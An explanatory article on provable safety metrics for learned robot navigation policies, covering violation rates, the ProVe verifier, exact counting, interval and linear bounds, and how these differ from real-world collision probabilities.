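# Provable safety metrics for learned robot policies and their use as training penalties

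## What can be proved about a robot policy

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that the network's output meets a stated condition for every input in some set. In robotics, the network is usually the policy, which maps what a robot senses to what it does. Since 2020, Davide Corsi, Enrico Marchesini, Luca Marzari, Alessandro Farinelli and their co-authors, most of them at the University of Verona when the work began, have studied a quantitative version of the problem. They ask on what share of the relevant inputs a policy breaks a given safety rule. This share is the violation rate. They use it to compare finished policies and, mostly in a faster estimated form, as a penalty during training. The published figures are not all equally certain, since some are proved and others are measured on random samples.

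### A robot without a map

The usual test case is the TurtleBot3, a small, fairly cheap wheeled robot that has to reach a target in an arena without a map. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023), the policy receives thirteen numbers at each step: eleven laser distances to the nearest objects, plus the distance and heading of the target. It returns one of a small set of movements, each with its own forward and turning speed. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) uses a smaller network, which takes readings from seven laser beams 30 degrees apart and has two hidden layers of 16 neurons and three outputs for forward, left and right. The robot makes the movement with the highest output. The set-up has changed little since. *ROVER* (2025), a method for verifying robot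 behaviour over time, uses the same robot with 24 laser points, a constant forward speed and five turning speeds.

The policy learns to map sensor readings to movements by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error, here in a simulator. At each time step the policy receives a state s (the sensor readings and target position) and outputs an action a, and the simulator returns a reward r. Amir and colleagues set the reward at three times the distance gained towards the target, minus 0.001 for every step, plus 1 for arriving and minus 1 for hitting an obstacle. A step that brings the robot 0.1 closer therefore has a reward of 0.299. The goal of training is to maximize the expected discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is just below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives twenty steps from now counts as about 0.82.

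The policy gradient is a common way to search for such a policy. During training, the network outputs a probability for each action, and the simulator samples an action from those probabilities. After a batch of runs, the training program adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by a high return become more probable and those followed by a low return become less probable. The gradient passes only through the policy's probabilities, so the reward can be any number the program can compute, even one that changes discontinuously. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used variant, trains a second network to predict the return and credits each action with the difference between the actual and predicted return. It also limits how much a single update can change the policy, because large changes tend to undo earlier progress.

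This scheme usually represents safety as an indicator cost, which is 1 when the robot does something unsafe, such as colliding, and 0 otherwise. The designer can subtract this cost from the reward or limit its expected total. Marchesini and colleagues object that the signal is sparse. A collision in one state gives no information about neighbouring states where the same movement would also cause a collision, so the robot has to collide many times before it learns where the movement is unsafe. They propose instead a penalty that reflects the policy's decisions over a whole region of inputs. This requires a way to measure those decisions without causing collisions.

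### Testing and proof

Developers normally test whether a trained policy is safe by letting it drive and counting the collisions. The count supports statistical claims about further runs in similar arenas, but not claims about sensor readings that never came up in testing. Almost all readings fall in that second group, because the thirteen-input robot has more than 10²⁶ possible readings even when every input is rounded to two decimals.

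A robot with one sensor shows the difference. Let d be the distance to the obstacle ahead, scaled so that 1 is the laser's full range, and let the rule forbid driving forward for every d from 0 to 0.05. Marchesini and colleagues measured 0.05 as the shortest distance at which their robot, at top speed, can still turn away from an obstacle ahead. Suppose the policy drives forward whenever d exceeds 0.03. If the test runs are slow enough for the robot to turn away from 0.03, it finishes all of them without a collision, just as a policy that obeys the rule would, but it crashes at full speed.

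Amir and colleagues found this kind of gap on a large scale. They trained policies with three different algorithms and kept 780 that had reached the target in at least 96% of training episodes. They then checked these policies against three single-step rules, each of which forbids moving forward when an obstacle is straight ahead or slightly to one side and there is free space to turn into. Of the 780 policies, 752 broke at least one rule, including 236 of the 260 trained with PPO. Some of these faults may have already shown up in training, since a 96% success rate allows for some collisions. But the checks identified the 28 policies that broke none of the rules, which the success rates could not do, and most checks finished within seconds. In experiments on a physical robot, policies that had failed the checks did misbehave.

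The program that performs such a check, called a verifier, takes the network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output. It either proves that the condition holds for every input in the set or returns a counterexample. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a toy network that has two inputs between 0 and 1 and whose output should never fall below 0. The first layer turns the input (1, 0) into (5, −1). The next layer replaces negative values with zero, which leaves (5, 0), and the final output is −5, so this single input disproves the condition.

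Proving that no such input exists is harder, because there are infinitely many inputs to rule out. One technique is to compute the network's output for whole intervals of inputs instead of single points. In an example from Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021), *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, one input ranges over [0, 2] and the other over [1, 5], and interval arithmetic places the output in [6, 56]. The true range can be narrower, because the calculation ignores that different neurons depend on the same inputs and cannot all take their extreme values at once. Splitting the first interval in half and treating the halves separately narrows the result to [8, 54].

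Now suppose the rule requires an output below 55. The first calculation can't show whether the rule holds, because its result of 56 is too high but may not be produced by any real input. The second calculation proves the rule. A verifier that stopped after the first calculation would have to answer "unknown", which is unhelpful but not wrong. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard terms. A verifier is sound if every rule it reports as holding does hold. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches an answer other than "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. For networks of this type, the verification problem is NP-complete, and every known complete method has a running time that can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

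Searching for counterexamples without attempting a proof takes less computation. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, call this falsification and distinguish it from verification, because failing to find a counterexample does not prove that there are none. Amir and colleagues tried a search that follows the slope of the network's output towards a bad decision. It found 1,421 collision violations, while the verifier had found 2,126.

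Papers often report verdicts as SAT and UNSAT, but these labels do not have a fixed meaning. For Corsi and colleagues in 2021, SAT meant that the policy respected the property, while for Marzari and colleagues in 2023 it meant that the solver had satisfied the property's negation and so found a violation. The labels "holds" and "violated" avoid this ambiguity.

### Four grades of claim

Asking how much of a region is unsafe, rather than only whether any of it is, can produce answers of four different strengths.

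The strongest result is an exact value. Marzari and colleagues laid a grid over the two inputs of their toy network in steps of 0.01, which gives 101 × 101 = 10,201 points, and calculated that exactly 8,951 of them (87.7%) break the rule. The value is certain for that grid, but an exact count is infeasible for most networks of practical interest. On networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the count took more than three hours each time, and with five inputs it had not finished after 24 hours.

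A sound upper bound is a number that the true value provably cannot exceed. If a verifier has proved the one-sensor robot safe for d from 0 to 0.02 and then runs out of time, the violation rate is at most 60%, since three fifths of the region remains undecided; the true rate is 40%. Such a bound can never make a policy look safer than it is, but it can be too loose to be useful. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020) studied a network whose output varied over a range about 0.0091 wide, based on ten million samples. Neurify, a sound tool, computed a bound of 11 on that width when it had to treat all the inputs at once, which is correct but more than a thousand times too wide.

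Some bounds hold only with a stated probability. For one of the two-input networks, Marzari and colleagues ran a randomised algorithm that took 42 minutes and placed the violation rate between 19.7% and 22.6%, with a stated confidence of at least 99%. The exact count took 234 minutes and gave 20.78%. The confidence refers to the algorithm's random choices, not to how often the robot meets an obstacle. With the settings they chose, the guarantee for each end of the interval fails with a probability of at most 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. Adding the two failure probabilities gives a confidence of at least 98.4% that both ends hold, slightly below the paper's 99%.

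The weakest claim is an estimate without a guarantee. For each of three rules, Marchesini and colleagues drew 100 random inputs from the rule's region, ran the policy on them and counted the violations. Averaged over the rules and ten policies saved at random points in training, the estimated violation rate was 76.00%. ProVe, the verifier Corsi and colleagues published in 2021, computed 76.53%. The estimate took about 0.05 seconds and the verifier more than two and a half minutes. The two figures are close, but the paper states that sampling gives no formal guarantee about the policy. A confidence interval would turn the estimate into a bound that holds with a stated probability, but the paper does not give one. Sampling is least reliable when violations are rare. If a policy breaks its rule on 1% of a region, a sample of 100 random inputs will contain no violations about 37% of the time.

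When sampling is used to estimate a range of outputs rather than a share of inputs, it can also underestimate the range but never overestimate it, because every sampled output lies within the true range. In the comparison with Neurify, twenty samples gave a width of 0.0063 for a range whose true width was about 0.0091. A rule that depends on the missing part can therefore appear to hold when it does not, an error that a sound method rules out.

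### From the network to the moving robot

All four grades are claims about the network under a written rule, so they don't cover anything the rule leaves out. Amir and colleagues needed separate rules for obstacles slightly to the left and right because an object can be just outside the front laser's view and still be in the robot's way. A policy that provably obeys the rule for obstacles straight ahead may drive into such an object. Corsi and colleagues examined an aircraft collision-avoidance network that satisfies all fifteen of the safety properties researchers customarily check. It still had an estimated collision rate of 0.56% when judged against a dataset of critical situations and the correct response to each.

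The mismatch can also run the other way. In CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart has to balance a pole, the same authors compared the states that a policy passed through in 10,000 episodes with the inputs on which it broke a safety rule, and found that the policy seldom encountered those inputs. A violation rate gives every input in the region the same weight, however rare it is in practice, so Corsi and colleagues had already cautioned in 2020 that it does not measure the probability of a violation during operation.

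A proof about a robot's motion has to cover the closed loop of the policy and its surroundings, in which each action changes the next input. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes this from checking a single decision, which needs no model of the environment. Verifiers made for other neural networks can therefore check a robot policy's single decisions with little change. Checking a whole run requires dynamics that are known or that the analyst can safely approximate, and the set of situations to cover grows quickly with the number of steps. A policy that passes the check at every single step may still lead to a collision because small errors add up. Only three entries in the survey's table of tools analyze more than one step.

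## How a violation is defined and measured

A safety property consists of an input region and an action that the policy must not choose anywhere in that region. Marchesini and colleagues wrote three main properties for the TurtleBot3, which forbid driving forward when an obstacle is close in front, turning left when one is close on the left, and turning right when one is close on the right. A verifier needs numeric bounds in place of "close", so each rule must give an interval for each of the policy's thirteen inputs.

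### The front-obstacle property

In full, the rule about obstacles in front is:

x₀, …, x₄ ∈ [0, 1] and x₅ ∈ [0, 0.05] and x₆, …, x₁₀ ∈ [0, 1] and x₁₁, x₁₂ ∈ [−1, 1] ⇒ a ≠ 4

Here x₀ to x₁₀ are the eleven laser distances, x₅ is the distance straight ahead, x₁₁ and x₁₂ are the distance and heading of the target, and action 4 is the forward movement. The property restricts only x₅ and allows any value for the other inputs, because an obstacle right in front of the robot is dangerous wherever the target is. The region therefore makes up a twentieth of all possible inputs.

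The limit of 0.05 depends on the robot's top speed. A robot moving at speed v and turning at rate ω follows a circle of radius v/ω. If we ignore its width, it can turn away from a wall straight ahead only if the wall is at least that far away, so doubling the speed doubles the distance it needs. Marchesini and colleagues measured the distance on their robot instead of calculating it. In a similar example from 2021, Corsi and colleagues assumed a distance of 0.07 metres for a drone, again at top speed. The current speed is not an input in either case, so a single limit has to be safe at every speed, and the property also counts some decisions that would be harmless at lower speeds.

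The same sentence can lead to a very different region. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) gives an example with five lasers. It limits the front reading to [0, 0.05] as before, but also requires the readings on either side of it to lie in [0.03, 0.08] and the two outermost readings in [0.95, 1]. This describes an obstacle across the three middle beams with free space to the left and right. The region contains one in 3.2 million of the possible inputs, and restricting the front laser alone would give a region 160,000 times as large. A policy could do well on one region and badly on the other.

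### Never chosen or always last

To check a property, a verifier has to express "never choose action k" in terms of the network's outputs y₁, …, yₙ, which are the scores of the n actions. Marchesini and colleagues give this condition:

y_k < y_i for every i ≠ k

It is stricter than the sentence it stands for, because it requires the forbidden action to score below every other action. A policy that picks the highest score avoids action k as long as any other action scores higher:

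y_k < max y_i, taken over all i ≠ k

Suppose forward, left and right score 2, 1 and 3, and the rule forbids forward. The robot obeys the rule by turning right, but the stricter condition, that forward must score lowest, fails because forward scores above left. If a policy ranked the three actions at random, forward would come first a third of the time but would fail to come last two thirds of the time, so the stricter condition would double the apparent violation rate. With the six actions that Marzari and colleagues gave their robot, the rate would be five times as high.

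The algorithm Marchesini and colleagues used for their estimates counts only inputs on which the policy chooses the forbidden action. It subtracts that action's score from all the scores and records a violation if the largest result is zero or less. In their worked example, the scores are 3, 1 and 2, and the robot should avoid the first action. The subtraction gives 0, −2 and −1, so the input is a violation. If the scores were 2, 1 and 3, the subtraction would give 0, −1 and 1, and the input would not be a violation.

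The stricter inequality therefore looks like a notation error that did not affect the results. The algorithm's estimates are within one percentage point of the verifier ProVe's results on each of the three properties, which would be unlikely if ProVe had checked a different condition. Corsi and colleagues described the correct condition in 2021 for a robot arm, where the score of the forbidden rotation must be "lower than at least one of the others". The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues also gives the correct condition, that the larger of the two turning scores must exceed y₀, the score for forward.

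This check fits a policy that always takes its highest-scoring action. During PPO training, however, the robot samples its actions from the policy's probabilities. A policy that assigns 60% to turning left and 40% to driving forward does not violate the front-obstacle property, but in training it would still drive forward 40% of the time. Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli deal with this by using the deterministic version of the policy for evaluation and sampling actions only for exploration.

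### The violation rate

The formula for the violation rate is:

violation rate = |R′| / |R|

R is the input region, R′ is the part of R where the policy chooses the forbidden action, and the bars stand for volume. Corsi and colleagues introduced the violation rate in 2021, along with its complement, the safe rate. When every input has its own interval, the volume of the region is the product of the interval widths. For the front-obstacle property this is 0.05 × 2 × 2 = 0.2, since the ten other lasers each contribute a factor of 1. A policy that drives forward in a part of this region with volume 0.05 has a violation rate of 25% and a safe rate of 75%.

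Marzari and colleagues count grid points instead of measuring volume, so the 87.7% violation rate for their toy network is the share of grid points that violate the safety property. They do not regard the grid as a practical limitation, because a computer stores only a limited number of digits. Their method also works without a grid if the verifier can handle continuous values.

A coarse grid can still distort the result, as the one-sensor robot shows. Its network gives driving forward at distance d a score of 100d − 3 and turning a constant score of 0, so forward has the higher score whenever d exceeds 0.03. On the region from 0 to 0.05, the exact violation rate is 0.02 / 0.05 = 40%. A grid with steps of 0.01 has six points in this region, and two of them, 0.04 and 0.05, are violations, which gives 33%. With steps of 0.001, 20 of the 51 points are violations, or 39%.

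Ties can also change the violation rate measured on a coarse grid. At d = 0.03 both actions score 0, which Marchesini and colleagues' algorithm would count as a violation. This would raise the rate on the six-point grid from 33% to 50%. The exact rate would stay at 40%, because a single point has no length.

### Continuous actions

Some policies output a speed directly instead of scoring a list of movements. For these policies, a property can require the output to stay within an interval, for example below a motor's speed limit. Forbidding a single speed would achieve little, since a policy that may not output 0.5 could output 0.5001. Corsi and colleagues credit the interval requirement, an older standard form of a property, to Liu and colleagues. The violation rate is the share of the input region on which the output leaves the interval.

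Suppose the one-sensor robot's network outputs a forward speed of 20d − 0.6, and the rule forbids forward speeds above 0 when d is between 0 and 0.05. The speed is positive when d exceeds 0.03, so the violation rate is again 40%. If the rule instead allows speeds up to 0.2, the speed exceeds the limit only when d is above 0.04, and the rate falls to 20%. The designer therefore has to justify the limit on the output as well as the limits on the inputs.

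Marchesini and colleagues used a version of this for a simulated drone, for which safety properties are hard to write by hand. Whenever the drone did something unsafe, they drew a region of fixed size 0.05 around that state and forbade actions similar "up to decimal precision" to the one that had led to it. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) applied the rate to a wheeled robot with fifteen lasers and two continuous outputs, forward speed and turning speed.

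### Why every input has the same weight

If the region for the one-sensor robot extends from 0 to 0.10 instead of 0.05, the unsafe part has length 0.07 and the violation rate rises from 40% to 70%, although the policy is the same. The larger region makes sense if the robot's top speed has doubled, because it then needs twice the distance to turn away. If the top speed has not changed, the extra violations are decisions to drive forward when the robot could still avoid the obstacle. Violation rates can therefore be compared between policies only if the region is the same.

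The violation rate also doesn't depend on where the robot goes. Suppose that, within the region from 0 to 0.05, the robot's surroundings only produce distances between 0.04 and 0.05. The policy's violation rate is 40%, but it breaks the rule on every input it meets in that region. Another policy drives forward below 0.03 and turns at all greater distances. Its violation rate is 60%, but it never breaks the rule in these surroundings, so it would be the better choice here.

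With many sensors, most of the region can consist of readings that seldom or never occur, because the intervals let each laser vary independently, while real obstacles usually cover several beams at once. In Corsi and colleagues' 2021 set-up, eleven lasers cover the half-circle in front of the TurtleBot3, 18 degrees apart. If the robot faces a flat wall at a distance of 0.05, the beams on either side of the front one measure about 0.053. Under a property with the same form as the front-obstacle property, both of these beams read less than 0.1 in only 1% of the region. A policy could therefore drive into every such wall and still have a violation rate of 1% or less.

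A small region like the five-laser example covers fewer implausible readings, but it also misses more of the situations in which driving forward is dangerous.

### The rate as a probability

Several of the papers nevertheless describe the violation rate as a probability. In 2021, Corsi and colleagues called it an upper bound on the actual probability of failure. They based this on the simulated CartPole task, in which the policy seldom reached the inputs where it broke the rule. The bound can fail for the one-sensor robot, which has a violation rate of 40%, because all the inputs it meets in the region can be unsafe.

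They also compared six aircraft collision-avoidance networks on two properties, which forbid turning towards an intruder that is close on the left or right:

| Violation rate | Estimated collision rate |
|---|---|
| about 50% | 14.21% |
| about 40% | 9.34% |
| about 30% | 8.22% |
| about 20% | 5.04% |
| about 10% | 3.71% |
| about 5% | 0.72% |

The estimated collision rate falls as the violation rate falls, and is always the lower of the two. This is good evidence that the violation rate can rank policies for this task, especially since all six policies had reached the same maximum reward. But the collision estimates come from one dataset of critical situations, and a different mix of situations could change them without changing the violation rates. The comparison therefore supports a correlation between the two rates, but doesn't establish the violation rate as an upper bound on the collision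 rate.

In 2023, Marzari and colleagues described the rate as an estimate of the probability of an unsafe action. They explained that about eight of ten inputs drawn uniformly at random from the toy network's region will probably break the rule (the expected number is 8.8). This is correct for inputs drawn this way, but a robot's inputs are not uniform random draws, because they depend on its surroundings and its own earlier actions.

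The probability of a violation during a whole run can be higher than the violation rate. A robot with a violation rate of 1% that makes twenty independent decisions in the region has about an 18% chance of breaking the rule at least once. A violation does not always cause a collision, because the robot may be moving slowly enough to turn away at the next step.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) distinguishes the volume of a set of inputs from the share of visited states that fall in it. It studies a shield that intervenes when the policy's input lies outside the part of the input space that a verifier has certified. It relates the volume of the uncertified part to how often the shield intervenes and how much this reduces performance.

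The violation rate measures volume, so using it to bound how often the policy breaks the rule requires a limit on how concentrated the robot's visits are. Suppose each part of the region receives a share of the visits at most K times its share of the volume. Then the share of visits on which the policy breaks the rule is at most K times the violation rate. If the one-sensor robot's visits are spread evenly between 0.04 and 0.05, they fall in a fifth of the region, so K is 5. With a violation rate of 40%, the bound is 200%, which is uninformative because no share can exceed 100%. With the same K, a policy with a violation rate of 1% would break the rule on at most 5% of its visits.

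This bound weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows. If a robot has thirteen inputs and its visits spread evenly over half of each interval, K is 2¹³ = 8,192. A violation rate of 0.01% would then allow violations on up to 82% of visits. Only a proved rate of zero avoids this problem, because the region then contains no unsafe inputs. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues also distinguishes the size of an unsafe region from its probability mass, listing them as alternative measures of the remaining risk.

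Measuring how often a robot breaks a rule in practice requires counting violations in actual runs. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, reports a "safety violation rate", the share of runs that break at least one rule. It also reports violations relative to the number of events that trigger a rule, because a robot that stalls early can appear safe by never reaching a risky situation.

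A passive policy can score well on input volume too. A robot that turns on the spot whatever its sensors show never breaks the rule against driving forward, even though it never reaches its target. In 2021, Corsi and colleagues found surprisingly high safe rates early in training. They attributed these to robots that had not yet learned the task and tended to stay still or move around the same point.

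### The adversarial rate

The adversarial rate of Corsi and colleagues is also the percentage of the input region on which a policy breaks its safety properties, and they sometimes use the two names interchangeably. But they divide the region into smaller parts and calculate the rate for each, which lets them map the violations. If the one-sensor robot's region is split into five equal parts, the rates are 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% and 100%. Their average is the overall rate of 40%, but the separate rates also show that all the violations lie above 0.03.

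Corsi and colleagues first tested this in Jumping World, a simulated grid in which an agent must reach a target without entering a cell occupied by an obstacle. The policy receives a noisy reading of its position, four obstacle signals and the target's coordinates, and chooses one of four directions. The rule forbids moving towards a detected obstacle. Since each move has a known result, the rule covers every way to collide, so a policy with an adversarial rate of zero could not collide.

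They tested 25 policies for 500 episodes each, or about 120,000 actions per policy, and saw no collisions. Yet the adversarial rates they report for the five training seeds (the numbers that initialize the randomness in training) were between 0.05% and 0.09%. When they started the agents near inputs that the verifier had identified as violations, the collision rate rose to between 1.1% and 2.1%. Only the starting points had changed, so a policy's collision rate can depend heavily on which inputs it receives.

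The wheeled robot gave a similar result, with much higher collision rates:

| Policy | Adversarial rate | Collision rate in ordinary tests | Collision rate near violating inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 2% | 23% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1% | 17% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 2% | 21% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 1% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 1% | 19% |

For policies 0 and 4, even the ordinary collision rate is higher than the adversarial rate. These differences are within the reported variation, and the properties do not cover every way this robot can collide, so the differences alone do not refute the upper bound. The bound fails more clearly when the tests concentrate on the dangerous part of the region, where the collision rate is 7 to 24 times the adversarial rate (last column).

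Larger networks tended to have higher adversarial rates. On the navigation task, the average rose from 1.69% for two hidden layers of 32 neurons to 4.59% for six layers of 256. Each average covers only the four best policies of that size, and the results for the three smaller sizes overlap considerably, so the evidence for a steady increase is weaker than the averages suggest.

The maps also show that policies with similar overall results can fail in different places. In Jumping World, five policies trained with the same settings had violations concentrated in different parts of the grid, and the violations moved between versions of a single policy saved 20 training episodes apart. On the navigation task, Corsi and colleagues started policies 1 to 4 near the violating inputs of policy 0. These four policies collided in 1% to 3% of the tests, compared with 17% to 21% near their own violating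 inputs.

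## Computing the violation rate with proof

Corsi and colleagues built their verifier, ProVe, on interval propagation, which carries intervals of inputs through the network layer by layer to compute limits on the action scores. ProVe uses these limits to prove which parts of an input region are safe and which are not.

### Interval propagation

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. Suppose an input lies between l and u and has the weight w. If w is positive, the product is largest when the input equals u, and if w is negative, it is largest when the input equals l. In both cases the product lies between

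max(w, 0) · l + min(w, 0) · u and max(w, 0) · u + min(w, 0) · l

For example, an input between 0 and 2 with a weight of −2 contributes between −4 and 0. The verifier adds up these limits over all the inputs, adds the bias, and applies the activation function to both ends of the interval. This is valid for any activation function that never decreases, including the usual choice, ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The resulting intervals are the inputs to the next layer.

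The bounds of [6, 56] and [8, 54] in Corsi and colleagues' example show where the method loses precision. One network that produces both computes 3x₀ + 10x₁ in one neuron and 2x₀ in another, then subtracts the second from the first. With x₀ in [0, 2] and x₁ in [1, 5], the neurons lie in [10, 56] and [0, 4], so the method bounds the output by [6, 56]. But the output could only reach 56 if x₀ were 2 in the first neuron and 0 in the second. The output equals x₀ + 10x₁, which ranges from 10 to 52.

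Splitting the range of x₀ in half limits how far its two assumed values can differ. The halves give [8, 53] and [9, 54], or [8, 54] together, and quarters would give [9, 53]. Each halving also halves the error at each end. Splitting x₁ would not help, because x₁ enters the calculation only once. The choice of input to split can therefore matter a lot, although in 2020 Corsi and colleagues found no significant gain from splitting the largest piece first instead of choosing at random.

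### How ProVe works

ProVe splits a property's input region into pieces, propagates each piece through the network and compares the resulting intervals for the action scores. A piece is safe if some permitted action's lower limit is above the forbidden action's upper limit, because the policy then never selects the forbidden action. It is unsafe if the forbidden action's lower limit is above the upper limits of all the other actions. If neither condition holds, the piece is undecided and ProVe splits it again. A user-set resolution ε limits how small the pieces can become.

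For the one-sensor robot, the score for turning is always 0 and the score for forward is 100d − 3. Over the whole region, where d runs from 0 to 0.05, the forward score lies between −3 and 2, so the first comparison leaves the region undecided. After one split, the forward score in the lower half is at most −0.5, so that half is safe, but the upper half is still undecided. Splitting the upper half at 0.0375 gives an unsafe upper piece, where the forward score is at least 0.75, and an undecided lower piece. The table continues this way, halving only the undecided piece each time.

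| Splits | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Range for the violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% to 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% to 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% to 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% to 50% |
| 4 | 56.25% | 37.5% | 6.25% | 37.5% to 43.75% |
| 5 | 59.375% | 37.5% | 3.125% | 37.5% to 40.625% |

The true rate of 40% always lies within the range. The undecided piece always contains 0.03, where the policy switches from turning to driving forward.

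With two sensors, this switch is usually a line instead of a single point, and halving the width of the pieces roughly doubles the number that the line crosses. With thirteen inputs, halving every interval once can multiply the number of undecided pieces by 2¹², or 4,096.

ProVe speeds this up by processing many pieces in parallel on a graphics processor. It stores each piece as a matrix row that lists the lower and upper limits of every input, and it splits all the rows with a single matrix multiplication. As published, this multiplication leaves a narrow gap between the two halves of each piece, with a width proportional to ε. The proof doesn't cover sensor readings that fall into these gaps. For the TurtleBot3, Corsi and colleagues set ε to the precision of the laser sensor.

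They compared ProVe with Neurify on fifteen standard properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Neurify computes tighter bounds but is harder to run in parallel. ProVe took 1,163 seconds in total and Neurify 25,527, about 22 times as long. Most of the difference comes from one property, which took Neurify 19,352 seconds and ProVe 340. Without that property, ProVe is still about 7.5 times as fast. ProVe was slower on four of the fifteen properties, which they attribute to the time needed to load data into the graphics processor's memory.

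ProVe also returns a list of the unsafe pieces. Corsi and colleagues suggest that a robot arm could search this list before each movement to check whether its current input lies in an unsafe piece. For their trained arm policies, the search took less than 0.01 seconds, which is the time the arm needs for a two-degree step. They calculated that at a violation rate of about 12%, the longer list would take about 1.02 seconds to search, which is too slow.

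If some pieces are still undecided at resolution ε, the violation rate depends on how the program counts them. Counting them as violations gives an upper bound. If ProVe stopped after two splits, for example, the one-sensor robot would have a rate of 50% instead of the true 40%. Leaving them out would give 25%, which would make the policy look safer than it is. The published pseudocode adds a piece to the rate only after proving a violation, and has no rule for pieces left over at ε. Marzari and colleagues note that a count based on an incomplete verifier can be too high, which happens if undecided pieces count as violations.

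### The exact count

A piece can be undecided because it contains both safe and unsafe inputs, or because the bounds are too loose to show that all its inputs are alike. The exact count that Marzari and colleagues published in 2023 avoids the problem of loose bounds by asking a complete verifier two questions about each piece:

1. Does the piece contain an input that breaks the rule? If not, the whole piece is safe.
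2. Does it contain an input that obeys the rule? If not, the whole piece is unsafe.

If both answers are yes, the procedure halves the piece and repeats the questions. At the end, it adds up the sizes of the unsafe pieces to get the violation rate. The second question is the first with the output condition negated, so any complete verifier can answer both, and a faster verifier speeds up the count.

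The procedure may need a grid to finish. The one-sensor robot's policy switches three fifths of the way across the region, and repeated halving never puts a boundary exactly there. On a continuous region, one mixed piece would always remain, even with a perfect verifier. On a grid with steps of 0.001, the region has 51 points, and six rounds of halving reduce every piece to a single point.

Even one such check can take more than a minute. Marzari and colleagues ran one check on each of five aircraft networks with α,β-CROWN, a current verifier. It took about 8 seconds to find a violation in each of three networks, and 74 and 85 seconds to prove that the other two had none. The exact count requires checks like these on every piece. With an older verifier, it reached its 24-hour limit on the aircraft networks too.

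### Why counting is hard

The difficulty comes from the verification problem itself, which is NP-complete. A proposed violation is quick to check because it only takes one run of the network, but a fast method for finding one would also solve every other problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

The proof, which Marzari and colleagues adapt from earlier work by Guy Katz and co-authors, translates logical formulas into networks. Each formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to find true and false values that satisfy all the clauses at once. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It computes "not C" as 1 − C, and a clause with the terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ as

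1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

This equals 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The last layer adds up the clause values, so with n clauses the output is n exactly when the input satisfies the whole formula. If a rule forbids the output n, finding a violation means finding an input that satisfies the formula.

Each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one violating input, so counting the violations also counts the solutions. The counting problem is therefore #P-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems of counting answers that are each quick to check. Counting violations is at least as hard as determining whether any exist, because a count above zero means that they do.

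Both results make it unlikely that any exact method will be fast on every network. They are about the worst case, though, and a particular trained network may be much easier.

### Linear bounds

Interval propagation discards the connection between a neuron's value and the network's inputs. Most leading verifiers preserve it by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the inputs instead of two fixed numbers. In the example with the bounds [6, 56], the terms 3x₀ and −2x₀ then combine to x₀, which gives the exact range [10, 52] without splitting.

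ReLU is not linear, so the verifier has to enclose it between two straight lines. If the value z going into a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α from 0 to 1. The choice of α can make a large difference. Take the small network y = ReLU(x) − 0.5x, with x between −1 and 1. Interval propagation gives [−0.5, 1.5]. The upper line is 0.5x + 0.5, and subtracting 0.5x leaves an upper bound of 0.5. The lower bound is (α − 0.5)x, which can fall to −0.5 if α is 0 or 1 but is always 0 if α is 0.5. With the best α, the result is [0, 0.5], exactly the true range.

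α,β-CROWN searches for good values of α automatically, according to its developers' description in the report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. If the bounds are still too loose, it can split a neuron instead of an input. In one case z is negative and the ReLU returns 0, and in the other z is at least 0 and the ReLU returns z. The neuron is linear in each case, so it no longer adds any error. The β part of the method feeds these conditions on z back into the bounds.

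Linear bounds also make it easier to compare two actions. Suppose that, for x between 0 and 1, driving forward scores 5x and turning scores 5x + 1. Turning always scores 1 more, but the intervals [0, 5] and [1, 6] overlap, so ProVe would need to split the range of x into eight pieces to prove it. A verifier that bounds the difference between the scores obtains 1 immediately. In 2021, Corsi and colleagues objected that adapting standard verifiers to such comparisons required modifying the network by hand. Marzari and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that VNN-LIB, a standard format for properties, can express rankings of actions, so off-the-shelf verifiers can check them.

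### Run times for the whole unsafe set

These verifiers normally stop at the first violation, whereas a violation rate requires the size of the whole unsafe set. Methods that compute this set are much slower if they have to be exact. The survey reports that exact enumeration took 6,352 seconds on VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance task. PREMAP, which uses linear bounds to approximate the set, took 12.8 seconds and covered 90.8% of it. The survey gives an exact result only for VCAS, but it lists three approximate methods for all four tasks:

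| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 90.8% in 12.8 s | 90.48% in 0.65 s | 90.5% in 0.3 s |
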